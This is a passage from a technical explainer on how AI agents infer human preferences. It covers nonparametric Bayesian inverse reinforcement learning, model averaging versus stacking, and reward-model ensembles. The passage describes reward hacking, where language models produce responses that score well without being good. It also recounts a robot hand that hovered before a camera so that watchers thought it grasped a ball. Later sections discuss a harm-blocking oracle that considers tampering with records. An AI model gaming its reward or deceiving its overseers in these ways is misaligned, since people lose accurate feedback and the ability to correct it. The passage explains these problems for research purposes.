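The designer chooses a base distribution, which supplies new reward functions, and a concentration parameter α. Once the agent has sorted n people into clusters, the next person joins an existing cluster of size m with prior probability m/(n + α) and starts a new one with probability α/(n + α). With α = 1, the tenth person has a 10% chance of being a new type, and the hundredth has a 1% chance. The agent then multiplies these probabilities by how well each cluster's reward function explains what the person did. It always keeps some probability for a kind of person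 it hasn't met, although that probability shrinks as it meets more people.

Choi and Kim (2012), in *Nonparametric Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Multiple Reward Functions*, applied this to three simulated drivers, one of whom liked crashing into other cars. Their method grouped three unlabelled runs by each driver into 3.1 to 3.3 clusters on average, depending on the prior. Acting on the rewards it inferred lost less value (0.35) than acting on rewards inferred from each run separately (0.52), because the method could combine runs by the same driver. They also tried it on three runs by each of four players of the video game *Mario Bros*, who all had different styles. It found five clusters, putting one of the coin collector's runs in with the expert's and splitting the enemy killer's runs between two clusters.

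Some reward functions are hard to separate because they lead to similar behaviour. Katupilla and Lakshminath (2026), in *Nonparametric Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Data-Parallel Gibbs Sampling*, separated two types of simulated expert perfectly, scoring 1 on a scale where random grouping scores 0. With three types, the score fell to 0.58. The grid happened to have no blue objects, so an expert who loved blue and disliked red just avoided red, and often moved like the expert who loved black. On another grid, with all three colours, the score was 0.48. Changing α did not help, because the agent had too little evidence to tell these experts apart.

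The inferred number of clusters can be wrong even with unlimited data. *A simple example of Dirichlet process mixture inconsistency* (Miller and Harrison, 2013) fits a Dirichlet process mixture of bell curves to data from a single bell curve of the same width. The correct number of clusters is one, but its posterior probability goes to zero as data accumulate. Miller and Harrison showed the same failure for a wide range of models in *Inconsistency of Pitman-Yor process mixtures for the number of components* (2013).

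The prior is part of the explanation. With α = 1, the prior probability that one particular person is alone in a cluster and everyone else shares another is 1/(n − 1) times the probability that everyone shares a single cluster. Any of the n people could be the one alone, so these groupings together are about as probable as the single cluster, however large n becomes. Moving one person to a separate cluster barely worsens the fit, so more data don't rule out the extra cluster.

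This matters less if the agent is only predicting behaviour. Miller and Harrison note that these mixtures may work well for estimating a distribution, and *Analysis of the maximal posterior partition* (2016) points out that their result concerns the number of clusters, not which data belong together. But an agent should not conclude from an extra cluster that it has found a minority with different values, especially if it then plans to treat those people differently.

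### What the designer still has to get right

A Gaussian process is flexible only in the inputs that the designer gives it. Suppose the agent's only input is sweetness, and the customer has rated ten nut-free ice creams of the same sweetness. With the settings above, the agent's variance for that sweetness is about 0.01. It will be just as confident about an equally sweet ice cream with nuts, because its input is the same, even though the customer may be allergic. In Park and Collins's simulations, leaving out relevant inputs sharply increased the error, while adding irrelevant ones increased it only modestly. They recommend keeping any input that might matter. However, Bıyık and colleagues found that their method required a lot of computation when there were many inputs, and still needed a person to design them.

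The human model usually stays parametric. Levine and colleagues, Bıyık and colleagues, and Choi and Kim all chose its form in advance, and *Learning-based Dynamic Robot-to-Human Handover* (2025) does the same. Park and Collins let the agent learn how reliably a person chooses, but within the same basic formula. A flexible reward can hide a mistake in the human model. Suppose a customer tends to grab whichever tub is nearest the till. If shelf position is one of the agent's inputs, a Gaussian process can fit her purchases well by assigning high reward to ice cream from that shelf. A simpler reward function would have fitted badly, which might have alerted the designer. *Supervised Reward Inference* (Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) avoids specifying a human model by training on behaviour paired with known rewards, but this requires such data, and people must behave the same way when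 the system is in use as they did in the training data.

Computation also grows with the data. Fitting a Gaussian process normally requires inverting a matrix with a row for every data point, so ten times as much data takes about a thousand times as long. Levine and colleagues reduced the computation by representing the reward with a smaller set of points. This works well if those points cover the situations that matter, but it gives up some of the flexibility that was the reason for using a Gaussian process.

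### Inconsistency and brittleness

When there are finitely many possible observations, such as the flavours in a shop, the posterior converges to the truth as long as the prior gives positive probability to every neighbourhood of it. With infinitely many, this condition is not enough. *Nonparametric Bayesian Classification* describes a prior that gives positive probability to every open set of possible truths, but whose posterior converges to the truth for only a topologically negligible set of them.

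Persi Diaconis and David Freedman gave a more natural example in 1986. Suppose the diner's ratings scatter symmetrically around her real opinion, but the agent doesn't know the shape of the scatter. It puts a bell-curve prior on her opinion and a Dirichlet process prior, adjusted to be symmetric, on the scatter. For some shapes of scatter, its estimate of her opinion doesn't converge to the truth as she gives more ratings. A simple average of her ratings would converge, so in these cases the agent's flexibility about the noise makes it worse at learning what she thinks.

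Schwartz's theorem does not apply here because a distribution drawn from a Dirichlet process is always discrete, with all its probability on separate points. Its KL divergence from any smooth distribution is infinite, so the prior gives no probability to the neighbourhoods that Schwartz's condition requires. Choi and Kim's method avoids this problem because its Dirichlet process is over reward functions, and the human model turns each reward function into a probability for every action. Schwartz's condition is sufficient but not necessary, and *On the frequentist validity of Bayesian limits* (2016) gives an example of a model in which no prior can satisfy it.

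Another worry is that the posterior may depend on details of the prior that nobody can check. *On the Brittleness of Bayesian Inference* (Owhadi, Scovel and Sullivan, 2013) gives conditions under which arbitrarily small changes to the prior and the set of models can produce arbitrarily large changes in the agent's conclusion.

For example, suppose the diner gives ten ratings to three decimal places, and the agent believes that they scatter around her opinion with a standard deviation of 1. The probability of any exact set of ten ratings is then less than 1 in 10^33. A second prior differs only in giving a probability of one in a billion to the strange hypothesis that she hates the dish and will give exactly those ten ratings. The two priors are almost identical, but under the second, the odds in favor of the strange hypothesis are more than 10^24 to 1 after the ratings arrive.

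But nobody could have written down that hypothesis before seeing the ratings, so an ordinary prior that a designer fixes in advance is very unlikely to contain it. The example also depends on the agent treating the ratings as accurate to three decimal places. If the agent treats them as accurate only to the nearest whole point, a typical set of ten has a probability of about 1 in 2 million, and the odds are still about 500 to 1 against the strange hypothesis. The problem is also not unique to Bayesian methods, as *Brittleness of Bayesian inference and new Selberg formulas* (2013) acknowledges.

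These replies make it seem unlikely that a sensible prior would lead to disaster, but they don't rule it out. A designer can specify only a few features of a prior over functions, and many priors share those features. Owhadi and colleagues argue that learning and robustness conflict, because a prior that lets the agent learn a lot from precise data also makes its conclusions sensitive to small errors in the model.

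## Mixtures of many candidate models

Instead of using one prior over all smooth functions, a designer can give the agent a list of separate models and let the data decide how much each one counts. For the ice-cream customer, one model might have her picking her favourite flavour 88% of the time, another might have her taking whichever tub is nearest the till, and another might allow for the shop running out of chocolate. The agent gives each model a prior weight, updates the weights by Bayes' rule, and predicts with all the models at once:

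P(next choice | data) = Σ P(model k | data) · P(next choice | model k, data).

Statisticians call this Bayesian model averaging. It is appealing because the agent can include many models in case it needs one of them, and the useless ones soon lose their weight and do little damage.

### What a longer list costs

The log-loss of a prediction is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to what actually happened. Suppose one member of the mixture has prior weight w. The mixture's probability for a whole sequence of observations is a weighted sum over its members, and one term in the sum is w times this member's own probability for the sequence. The other terms can't be negative, so the sum is at least as large as that term. Taking logarithms gives

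total loss of the mixture ≤ total loss of the member + log(1/w).

*Memory-Based Meta-Learning on Non-Stationary Distributions* (2023) gives this derivation. The bound holds for every member and every possible sequence, even if none of the members is true, and it does not grow as data accumulate. With a thousand equally weighted models, the mixture's total log-loss is at most 6.9 nats (the unit for natural logarithms) higher than that of the best model. Doubling the number of models raises this limit by about 0.7 nats.

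The earlier agent considered only vanilla rates of 40% and 60% for a customer who chooses evenly. If it also gives the true rate of 50% a prior weight of one in a million, the mixture's total log loss exceeds that of the true rate by at most 13.8 nats. The 50% hypothesis gains an average of 0.0204 nats on each rival per choice, so it needs about 680 choices to make up for its low prior.

The figure of 680 choices assumes equal numbers of vanillas and chocolates. In practice one flavour usually outnumbers the other. Allowing for this, the 50% hypothesis has an even chance of holding most of the posterior after about 840 choices, and a 95% chance after about 1,360. This is slow, but an agent without the hypothesis never recovers. After 10,000 choices, its total log loss is on average about 190 nats higher than the true model's. A designer who takes an unlikely model seriously should give it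 more than a tiny prior weight. With a prior weight of one in a hundred, the 680 choices fall to about 230.

The bound covers only predictions of behaviour. Suppose an agent thinks there is a 10% chance that the diner adds a point to every rating out of politeness, and is otherwise open-minded about how much she likes the dish. After 100 ratings, it still gives politeness a chance of about 10%. A designer would want this, since the data cannot settle the question, but the mixture can only keep a doubt if someone included that possibility among the candidate models.

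Averaging can also be slow to shift weight to a model that improves with experience. *Learning with Random Learning Rates* (2018) describes this "catch-up phenomenon". A model with many parameters often predicts badly until it has enough data, and by the time it predicts best, its posterior weight is too low for the agent to use it. Suppose a detailed model of the customer, with different tastes for each season, falls 20 nats behind a simple model over her first 50 purchases and then gains 0.1 nats per purchase. The detailed model will have less weight than the simple one for another 200 purchases.

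To fix this, *Catching Up Faster by Switching Sooner* (2008) proposes putting the prior on schedules for switching between models. One schedule would use the simple model for 50 purchases and the detailed one after that. With a typical prior over schedules, this schedule starts roughly 9 nats behind the simple model, so the agent would move to the detailed model after about 90 further purchases instead of 200.

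Some Bayesians object that if this happens, the models or priors were poor and the designer should replace them. *Catching Up Faster by Switching Sooner* agrees that better models are preferable, but points out that a Bayesian who trusts the original prior must consider switching very unlikely, in advance, to help much. For example, they must put the chance of it saving 20 bits of log-loss below one in a million. Yet large savings occur in practice, which is evidence that people often use priors they should not fully believe.

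### Averaging and combining

Suppose the customer buys ice cream for herself half the time and for her daughter the other half. She loves vanilla and her daughter loves chocolate. The agent has two models, each with a single buyer and β = 2. The buyer prefers vanilla in one model and chocolate in the other. After 100 purchases, one flavour will typically be about eight ahead, and the agent's odds on the matching model will be about 9 million to 1. It will then predict that flavour with 88% confidence but be right only half the time. If it had kept a weight of one half on each model, it would have correctly predicted each flavour with 50% probability.

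The log-loss bound doesn't prevent this, because it guarantees only that the mixture does almost as well as its better member, and both members are poor. Minka (2002), in *Bayesian model averaging is not model combination*, explained that averaging assumes exactly one hypothesis produced all the data. The weights express only the agent's uncertainty about which one it was, and that uncertainty disappears as the data accumulate.

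In Minka's example, a point belongs to a class if it lies inside at least two of three overlapping circles, and each circle is a hypothesis. An equal vote among the circles classifies every point correctly. Bayesian model averaging concentrates its weight on whichever circle fits slightly better, so its accuracy falls as data accumulates. Even if two hypotheses had error rates of 20% and 19.99%, averaging would eventually put all its weight on the second. Minka proposes applying Bayes' rule to a larger space, in which each hypothesis is a weighted combination of the original ones. In the ice-cream case, the agent would then learn that an equal combination predicts best.

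Stacking chooses the combination directly. Yao, Vehtari and colleagues (2017), in *Using stacking to average Bayesian predictive distributions*, choose weights that add up to 1, none of them negative, to maximise

(1/n) Σᵢ log Σₖ wₖ · P(yᵢ | all data except yᵢ, model k).

In stacking, each model predicts every observation after learning only from the others, so a flexible model can't gain weight by memorising the data. The weights depend on how accurate the models' combined predictions are. For the mother and daughter, stacking would give each model about half the weight, however many purchases the agent saw. Predictively oriented posteriors apply a similar idea to continuous parameters.

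Yao and colleagues use three standard terms to explain when each method is suitable. A problem is M-closed if one of the models on the list is true, although nobody knows which. It is M-complete if the designer has a fuller model that she believes but leaves off the list, for example because it is too slow to compute with. It is M-open if she knows that the truth is not on the list and cannot write it down. Averaging suits M-closed problems, but in the other two cases it converges to the pseudo-true model. An agent learning what people want nearly always faces an M-open problem, since nobody can write down a complete model of a person.

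In one of their simulations, the data were scattered around 3.4 with a standard deviation of 1, and eight candidate models were centred at the whole numbers from 1 to 8. Averaging settled on the model centred at 3, while stacking settled on a combination of models that predicted better except in very small samples. They then added more copies of the model centred at 4. With 15 observations, averaging gave that model more weight as the copies increased and its predictions got worse, while stacking's predictions hardly changed. This is a danger for anyone who builds a long list of models of humans, because ten minor variations on one idea get ten times the prior weight of a different idea that appears once.

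They also compared the methods on regressions with 15 relevant variables. When each model could use only one variable, which made the problem M-open, stacking generally predicted best. In the M-closed version, the list included the full model, and most methods found it given enough data. Averaging did not, because a model's posterior weight is sensitive to the prior on its parameters. For a parameter that probably lies between −1 and 1, a bell-curve prior with a standard deviation of 10 is almost flat over that range. Widening it to 100 barely affects the estimate but cuts the model's posterior weight about tenfold. A designer who sets the prior's width carelessly can therefore make averaging go wrong even when the true model is on the list.

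Yao and colleagues found that stacking weights can be unstable in small samples, and that their approximation was poor with fewer than about five observations per parameter. The weights are also not probabilities that the models are true. If two models always make the same predictions, as they do for the polite diner, any split of their combined weight scores equally well, so an agent can't learn from the split whether the diner really likes the dish.

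### Ensembles of reward models

For systems built on language models, the nearest equivalent of a mixture is usually an ensemble of reward models. Developers train reward models, which are neural networks, on people's choices between pairs of responses, then use them to score a language model's responses during reinforcement learning from human feedback. The language model often learns to produce responses that score well without being good, which researchers call reward hacking or overoptimisation.

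Developers build an ensemble by training several reward models on mostly the same comparisons, with some randomness in each run, and treat disagreement between the models as uncertainty. In the simplest version, every member keeps the same weight, so the ensemble cannot collapse onto one member as a Bayesian mixture can. But if all the members make the same mistake, the ensemble gives no sign of it.

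Early results were discouraging. Gleave and Irving (2022), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, trained ensembles to predict which of two summaries people would prefer. If disagreement among an ensemble's members were informative, the ensemble should learn faster from people's answers to the comparisons its members disagree on most. Over 4,096 requested answers, choosing comparisons this way did no better than choosing them at random.

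To find out why, Gleave and Irving replaced the human answers with answers from a model whose exact probabilities they knew, so they could measure the error of each prediction. The correlation between the ensemble members' disagreement and the error was about 0.25 with 3 members, and never more than 0.36, even with 42. The ensemble's probabilities were roughly right on average, but disagreement among its members was a poor guide to which predictions were wrong. Gleave and Irving suspected that the members were too similar, because all had started from the same pretrained language model.

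Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) were more optimistic in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*. They used a large reward model in place of human judges and trained ensembles of five much smaller ones on its preferences. They compared three ways of scoring a response: the average of the five scores, the lowest of the five, and the average minus a penalty for disagreement.

When a system generated up to 12,500 responses and kept the highest-scoring one, ensembles improved the final result by up to about 30% over a typical single reward model. Reversing a quarter of the training labels to imitate human disagreement raised the gain to about 75%. With these labels, optimizing the average score too far still made the responses worse, but the two more cautious rules for combining scores avoided this. When the language model was trained by reinforcement learning, the cautious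 rules also required a small penalty for moving away from the original model. A single reward model required a penalty 20 times larger, which significantly reduced performance.

These experiments can't show whether ensembles catch mistakes about people, because they used a neural network as the standard of truth. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) used human preference data to test Gleave and Irving's suspicion directly. They pretrained five language models at each of three sizes, varying only the random seed within each size. They then turned each model into five reward models, giving 25 for each task and size. On familiar data, all 25 were about equally accurate. But when two reward models from different pretraining runs each picked the best of 16 responses, they chose different ones more than half the time.

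For summaries of Reddit posts, they compared each system's chosen summary with one from the original language model, using a larger reward model as the judge:

| Reward used to choose the summary | Share of comparisons won |
|---|---|
| A single reward model (average) | 85.3% |
| Five reward models sharing one pretraining run | 87.3% |
| Five reward models from different pretraining runs | 90% |

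More diverse ensembles did better, but their members still shared some errors. Training a chat assistant against the diverse ensemble raised the share of answers written as lists to about 50%, compared with roughly 8% in the human preference data. People in that data chose list answers no more often than they rejected them. Summaries doubled in length. When Eisenstein and colleagues rewarded factual accuracy instead, summaries became shorter and left out numbers, presumably because a vague summary makes fewer claims that could be wrong. In each case all five members gave the outputs high scores, so no rule for combining their scores would have helped.

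### When the members make the same mistake

Reward models can agree closely and still be wrong if their errors are correlated. Suppose each of five reward models has an error with a standard deviation of 1, and any two of their errors have correlation ρ. The spread between the models is then typically √(1 − ρ), while the error of their average is typically √(ρ + (1 − ρ)/5).

| Correlation between errors | Spread between the members | Actual error of the average |
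|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.45 |
| 0.5 | 0.71 | 0.77 |
| 0.9 | 0.32 | 0.96 |
| 1 | 0 | 1.00 |

As the members share more of their errors, the ensemble looks more certain but becomes less accurate. Adding members would barely help, since even a thousand would leave an error of 0.95 at a correlation of 0.9.

Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026) proved a version of this for language models in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*. They assume that the reward models have bounded scores and come independently from the same training process. The gap between a language model trained optimally on the average score of n reward models and one trained optimally on the process's average reward model then shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. The ensemble therefore removes reward hacking in the limit if that average reward model matches what people want, but if the process has a consistent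 bias, the language model learns it.

Their analysis also explains why training tends to favour responses that every member overrates. Under the usual objective, the ideal language model gives each response its original probability times exp(score/λ), rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 1, where λ is the strength of the penalty for moving away from the original model. If every member overrates long summaries by one point, then with λ = 1 a long summary becomes 2.7 times as likely as it should be, relative to a short one. With λ = 0.1, the factor is about 22,000. A small error that all the members share can therefore dominate the language model's behaviour if the penalty is weak enough.

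Newer methods have not clearly solved this. *RewardUQ* compared two kinds of ensemble with two other ways of estimating a reward model's uncertainty, and found that none was consistently best. The size and starting point of the underlying model mattered more than the method. Bigger models brought diminishing returns, which the paper attributes to their greater overconfidence. Some methods did much better when they started from a model already trained to judge responses, and the paper recommends starting from one. The advice makes sense for accuracy, but ensemble members that all start from the same model could make more similar errors. *RewardUQ* tested the methods on fixed benchmark questions, so its results don't show whether the uncertainty estimates would stay reliable against a language model trained to exploit them.

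Qiao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Process Reward Modeling with Reliability-and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief*, went back to something closer to a Bayesian mixture. Their reward models estimate the chance that a partly finished solution to a reasoning problem will reach the right answer. In place of equal weights, a separate network learns how much to trust each member on each problem. In effect, they give each member a weight proportional to

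prior × likelihood^η × exp(−predicted reward / T).

Here η is the learning rate, and T controls how far the weights shift towards the members with lower predictions. Qiao and colleagues found that this gave more accurate estimates and better final answers on several benchmarks. Letting the weights vary by problem improves on choosing a single member for every problem. However, these tasks have correct answers to check against, which people's preferences usually lack.

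### Preparing for the worst plausible model

Taking the lowest score in an ensemble is a simple form of a more general approach, in which the agent gives special weight to the plausible model with the worst outcome. Suppose an agent is deciding whether to serve a customer ice cream with nuts, and is 99% sure that she has no nut allergy. The ice cream is worth +1 to her if she has no allergy and −50 if she has one. Its expected value is 0.49, so an agent that averages over the two possibilities will serve it. A pessimistic agent that still considers the allergy plausible will plan for −50, and will serve something else or ask.

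Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, built an agent on this principle. It chooses the plan with the best expected reward under the worst of the plausible world models, and it can hand control to a mentor, such as a person, instead of experimenting. They proved that a sufficiently pessimistic agent will, with high probability, avoid causing kinds of events that have never happened before. The proof assumes that the agent gives the true model positive prior weight.

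*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) uses a similar idea to decide which actions to block. The proposed system has a countable list of theories, each giving a probability that an action will cause harm. The true theory is unknown, so the aim is to find an upper limit on the probability of harm under it.

If the observations are independent draws from one distribution, the system can set an upper limit on the true probability of harm. It multiplies each theory's posterior probability by the harm probability that theory gives, and picks the theory with the largest product. After enough observations, the true harm probability is no higher than the one this theory gives. However, the theorem does not specify how many observations are enough. Its independence assumption also rarely holds for an agent that acts on what it learns, because the agent's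 actions change the data it will see next.

Their other main result drops the assumption of independence. It relies on the fact that if the data come from the true theory, 1 divided by that theory's posterior probability never rises on average. So if the true theory has prior weight w, the chance that its posterior ever falls below δ · w is at most δ. The system ranks the theories by posterior probability and keeps a theory if its probability is at least a fraction α of the combined total for that theory and all those above it. If α is less than δ · w, the true theory always stays in the set with probability at least 1 − δ. The highest harm probability given by any theory in the set is then at least as high as the true one.

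With w = 1/1,000 and δ = 5%, α must be below 1 in 20,000. Suppose the allergy theory gives a 90% chance of harm from nuts, and the alternative gives none. The average chance of harm, weighted by each theory's probability, is 0.9%, so a system that used the average and blocked actions above 5% would allow the nuts. Under Bengio and colleagues' rule, it would keep blocking them until the allergy theory's probability fell below about 1 in 20,000. This caution is sensible if someone can ask the customer, but an agent with a long list of theories would nearly always find one that predicted disaster.

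Their experiment shows this trade-off. An agent chose among ten options in each of 10,000 short games, and a reward above a threshold caused an explosion that ended the game. With a very small α, the system blocked almost everything, so the agent rarely died but earned little. With α close to 1, the system seldom intervened and deaths were common. At intermediate values, it performed much like a system that used the average harm probability. The true theory was always among the agent's 1,024 candidates, so the experiment did not test what happens when it is missing.

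The approach also handles uncertainty that more data can't remove. Bengio and colleagues compare a theory that the system's records show when harm has occurred with a theory that they show only when someone has recorded harm. As long as the recording works, both theories predict the same data, so their relative odds don't change. With a small enough α, the system keeps both. If tampering with the records is harmful under the first theory, the system can block an action that would tamper with them, even though it has never observed tampering. An averaging agent would also keep both theories, but it might ignore the first if that theory's prior weight was low.

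The harm bounds require the true theory to have positive prior weight, because they concern what will actually happen. The log-loss bound holds without that assumption, since it compares the mixture only with models on the list. If the true theory is missing, the posterior will usually settle on a pseudo-true theory, which can be badly wrong about harm. For example, a model may predict every ordinary purchase perfectly but not represent allergies.

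A designer could try to guarantee that the mixture contains the true model by including every model that a computer program can express, with less weight for longer programs. If the true model of a person took 1,000 bits to write down, its prior weight might be about 2^−1000. The log-loss bound would then allow 693 extra nats, or about 34,000 choices' worth at 0.0204 nats per choice. The harm bound would become useless in practice, because α would have to be so small that the system could hardly ever dismiss a theory. No computer could run the full mixture anyway. Bengio and colleagues suggest that future bounds might use partial explanations, such as a short account of how one particular action could go wrong, so that no single theory has to describe everything correctly, but they leave this as an open problem.

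## Richer models of human behaviour, and what choices cannot reveal

A value learner with a flawed model of human behaviour can infer the wrong reward function even when the right one is among its candidates. *Model Mis-specification and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Steinhardt and Evans, 2017) considers mistakes about what a person could have done, what she knew or what she was planning. Suppose someone walks to a café, not knowing that it has closed. If the learner assumes she knew the opening hours, it will infer that she wanted a walk. Now suppose someone does a boring task for 99 days to reach an important goal on the hundredth. A model in which she enjoys boring tasks predicts her behaviour correctly 99% of the time. A model that correctly includes her goal could predict less accurately than that if it has even a small flaw elsewhere.

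Steinhardt and Evans give the example of a woman who has nine days to finish a tedious task, such as writing a paper. The effort is fixed at 1 unit, and the agent has to infer how much she values finishing. A rational person would start on the first day or never, since waiting only delays the reward, but this woman waits until the last day. They fitted two models to her behaviour. One treated her as rational apart from random mistakes, and estimated both the rate of mistakes and the reward. After six days of waiting, it gave a very high probability that finishing was worth less to her than the effort. When she did the work, it attributed the whole sequence to random mistakes, and its estimate of the reward returned to roughly where it had started.

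The other model allowed for hyperbolic discounting, a bias in which people give extra weight to whatever is immediate, so putting the work off until tomorrow always looks better. This model never assigned a high probability to her not caring. An assistant using the simpler model might have dropped the paper from her schedule on day six.

### Options the person did not have

In the empty-shop example, the ice-cream agent was wrong about the options. Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2020), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, give a similar example. A shopper buys an expensive bag of peanuts because its flashy packaging makes it the only one she notices. A robot that assumes she also considered the cheaper, fuller bag infers that she likes paying more for fewer peanuts.

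The experiments tested five kinds of error on four simulated 20 × 20 grids with patches of lava. A simulated person demonstrated the best route available to her, and the robot inferred how much she minded lava and long journeys. Regret is the reward the robot lost compared with a robot that knew her real options, so a negative number means the error helped.

| Robot's error about her options | Was the best route open to her? | Effect on confidence | Average regret |
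|---|---|---|---|
| Left out some that she had | Yes | Usually too confident | 0.04 |
| Added some that she lacked | Yes | Usually not confident enough | −0.04 |
| Both | Yes | Usually too confident | 0.00 |
| Added some that she lacked | No | Usually not confident enough | 0.23 |
| Both | No | Mixed | 2.06 |

In the last row, regret reached 24.7 in one case. This kind of error can lead the robot to infer the opposite of what the person wants. In one example, the person had only two routes, both bad, and took the one with slightly less lava. The robot's list of routes included shorter ones with less lava and none worse than hers, so it inferred that she wanted a long trip through lava.

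Jonnavittula and Losey (2020), in *I Know What You Meant*, studied people teaching a robot arm with a joystick. Suppose someone wants the arm to carry coffee upright, but she can't avoid spilling three quarters of it. If the robot assumes she could have kept the cup level, it will infer that she wants the coffee spilled.

The proofs assume a perfectly rational person, who always gives the best demonstration she can. Adding an option to the robot's list of what she could have done can then rule out reward functions under which she would have chosen that option, but it can never reinstate any. A robot that lists options she doesn't have therefore ends up at least as certain as it should be, and in the worst case gives probability 1 to a wrong reward function. If it instead omits options she does have, it ends up no more certain than it should be. In the worst case, it lists only the demonstration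 she gave and learns nothing.

Freedman and colleagues suggest assuming that people have many options, while Jonnavittula and Losey suggest assuming few. The disagreement may come from how each robot allows for human mistakes. Under Boltzmann rationality, an extra option can weaken the evidence that a choice provides. Suppose the ice-cream shop also sells French vanilla, worth 0.9 to someone who prefers vanilla and 0 to someone who prefers chocolate. With β = 2, buying plain vanilla then multiplies the odds that the buyer prefers vanilla by 4.8 instead of 7.4, because a vanilla lover could easily have bought the French vanilla. An agent that doesn't know about the French vanilla is overconfident, as in the first row of the table. However, both teams found their worst results when the robot believed that the person had turned down a better option that she never actually had.

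People try to demonstrate what they want, so a robot can't learn everything they are capable of just by waiting for them to show it. If someone with β = 5 can either tilt the cup or tip it over completely, the chance that she does the worse of the two even once in 50 demonstrations is at most 29%. Jonnavittula and Losey instead generated alternatives from each demonstration by adding noise, removing some joystick inputs or holding the inputs steady. Ten students taught a real robot arm three tasks that they could not demonstrate properly. The robot learned more accurate rewards with this method than when it assumed that the students could have shown it any movement. But the method needs tuning, and the right settings may vary with the task.

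### Treating bias as noise

The usual human model allows for mistakes but assumes that they are random. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, measured what happens when they are systematic. They started from the Bellman equation, which defines the value of a situation s for a rational person:

V(s) = max over a of Σ P(s′ | s, a) · [r(s, a, s′) + γ · V(s′)].

Here a is an action, P gives the probability of each next situation s′, and the discount factor γ sets how much she cares about the future. Changing one part of the equation at a time produces different biases. For example, lowering γ makes her short-sighted, and raising the probabilities of good outcomes makes her an optimist. Chan and colleagues simulated people with these biases in small random decision problems, each with 64 candidate reward functions, and calculated the exact posterior.

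When the agent treated a biased person as Boltzmann-rational, its posterior could give the true reward less probability than its prior did. Log-loss is high for confident mistakes. An ice-cream agent that stays at even odds has a log-loss of 0.69. If it moves to odds of 22,000 to 1 and is wrong half the time, its average log-loss is about 5.

If an agent correctly models how a person chooses, it can learn more from a biased person than from a rational one. Chan and colleagues simulated a driver merging into traffic. There were four candidate rewards, and the agent's prior over them had a log-loss of 1.39. When the driver planned seven steps ahead, she drove much the same way under all four rewards, and the agent's log-loss was still 1.38. When she planned only three steps ahead, the log-loss fell to 0.69, because a short-sighted driver who cared enough about speed left the road to overtake.

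### Learning the bias along with the preferences

If people have biases, the agent can treat them as something else to learn. In joint inference, each hypothesis combines a reward function r with a description b of how the person chooses, and Bayes' rule becomes

P(r, b | choices) ∝ P(choices | r, b) · P(r) · P(b).

Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman used this approach in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (2016) to infer people's preferences together with biases such as hyperbolic discounting. Similarly, the model that accounted for the procrastinator's behaviour didn't assume that she procrastinated, but could infer that she did.

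Joint inference covers only the biases that someone thought to include. In 2019, Rohin Shah and colleagues tried to have a neural network learn biases from demonstrations. Chan and colleagues report that this had very limited benefit over assuming Boltzmann rationality. Shah's team attributed the limited benefit to the network being less reliable than exact planning. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, add that Shah's team found it difficult to learn biases without prior knowledge of them.

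But a rough idea of the bias may be enough. In many of Chan and colleagues' simulations, an agent that knew the type of bias but not its strength still did much better than one that assumed Boltzmann rationality. So did an agent that thought the person discounted the future too steeply when she actually looked only a few steps ahead. Each simulated person had only one bias, whereas real people have many at once.

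In *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, Lang and Forré (2025) look for a model of human beliefs that is broad enough to work without being exactly right. They consider people who judge an AI system's work but may misunderstand what it did. In a well-known case, a simulated robot hand learned to hover between the camera and a ball because the people watching thought it was grasping the ball. If the system's model included this mistaken belief, the system could attribute their approval to grasping rather than to hovering.

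In Lang and Forré's model, a person cares about certain features of the work, and her rating is

Σ (amount of the feature she believes is present) × (value of the feature to her).

The work's real value to her is the same sum calculated with the actual amounts. If she overlooks a security flaw while rating computer code, her rating contains no information about how she feels about such flaws, and the system may infer a reward function that favours them. Lang and Forré use the term "ambiguity" for the differences in value that her feedback cannot reveal.

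They say that a model covers the true one if it can reproduce every combination of real values and ratings that the true model allows. For example, it might contain thousands of features, provided that the person's own features are weighted sums of them. The designer then doesn't need to know which features the person uses. They proved that a covering model has at least as much ambiguity as the true model, and that if its ambiguity is zero, the system can recover exactly what the person values. They suggest building one from the internal representations of a large AI model, but have not tested this. Checking that such a model covers a person's beliefs would also be difficult.

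### How accurate the human model has to be

No model of human behaviour will be perfect, so it matters how quickly errors in the model turn into errors in the inferred reward. Hong and colleagues measured the model's error as the KL divergence between people's actual behaviour and the behaviour the model predicts. They studied an agent that chooses the best-fitting reward function instead of keeping a full posterior.

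The first result is discouraging because it shows that a small error in the agent's model of a person can cause a large error in the inferred reward. When actions vary continuously, for any set of demonstrations there is a possible person whose behaviour is arbitrarily close to the agent's model, but for whom the squared error in the inferred reward is more than half the largest possible. The proof constructs a person who slightly favours the exact actions in the data, a bias that real people are unlikely to have.

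Their second result says that the error is usually manageable if the probability of each action responds smoothly to the reward. Formally, the log-probability must curve downwards as the reward parameters change, with a curvature of at least c. Then, on average,

squared error in the reward ≤ (2/c) × KL divergence.

Suppose a customer values vanilla at 1 more than chocolate and has a β of 1.8, but the agent assumes β is 2. With enough data, the agent infers a difference of 0.9, a squared error of 0.01. If differences can be no larger than 1, then c is 0.42, the KL divergence is 0.0023, and the bound on the squared error is 0.011. But if differences could be as large as 5, customers with strong preferences would almost never choose the worse flavour, so their choices would reveal little about how strong those preferences were. The bound would then be about 11,000 times the KL divergence, so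 it would guarantee very little.

Hong and colleagues tested this on three grid worlds and a game in which players land a spacecraft. In simulations, the error in the inferred reward grew steadily as the person's bias increased, and small errors in the model never caused large errors in the reward. They then trained a policy to imitate ten real players, who tended to misjudge gravity and crash before reaching the landing pad. As they moved the agent's model of the player from near-perfect play towards this policy, the inferred reward improved. This is encouraging, but they already had the policy as a target. Researchers without such a target could fix one bias in their model and make another worse.

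Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, asked which errors do no harm at all once the agent has unlimited data. The answer depends on the model that the agent uses:

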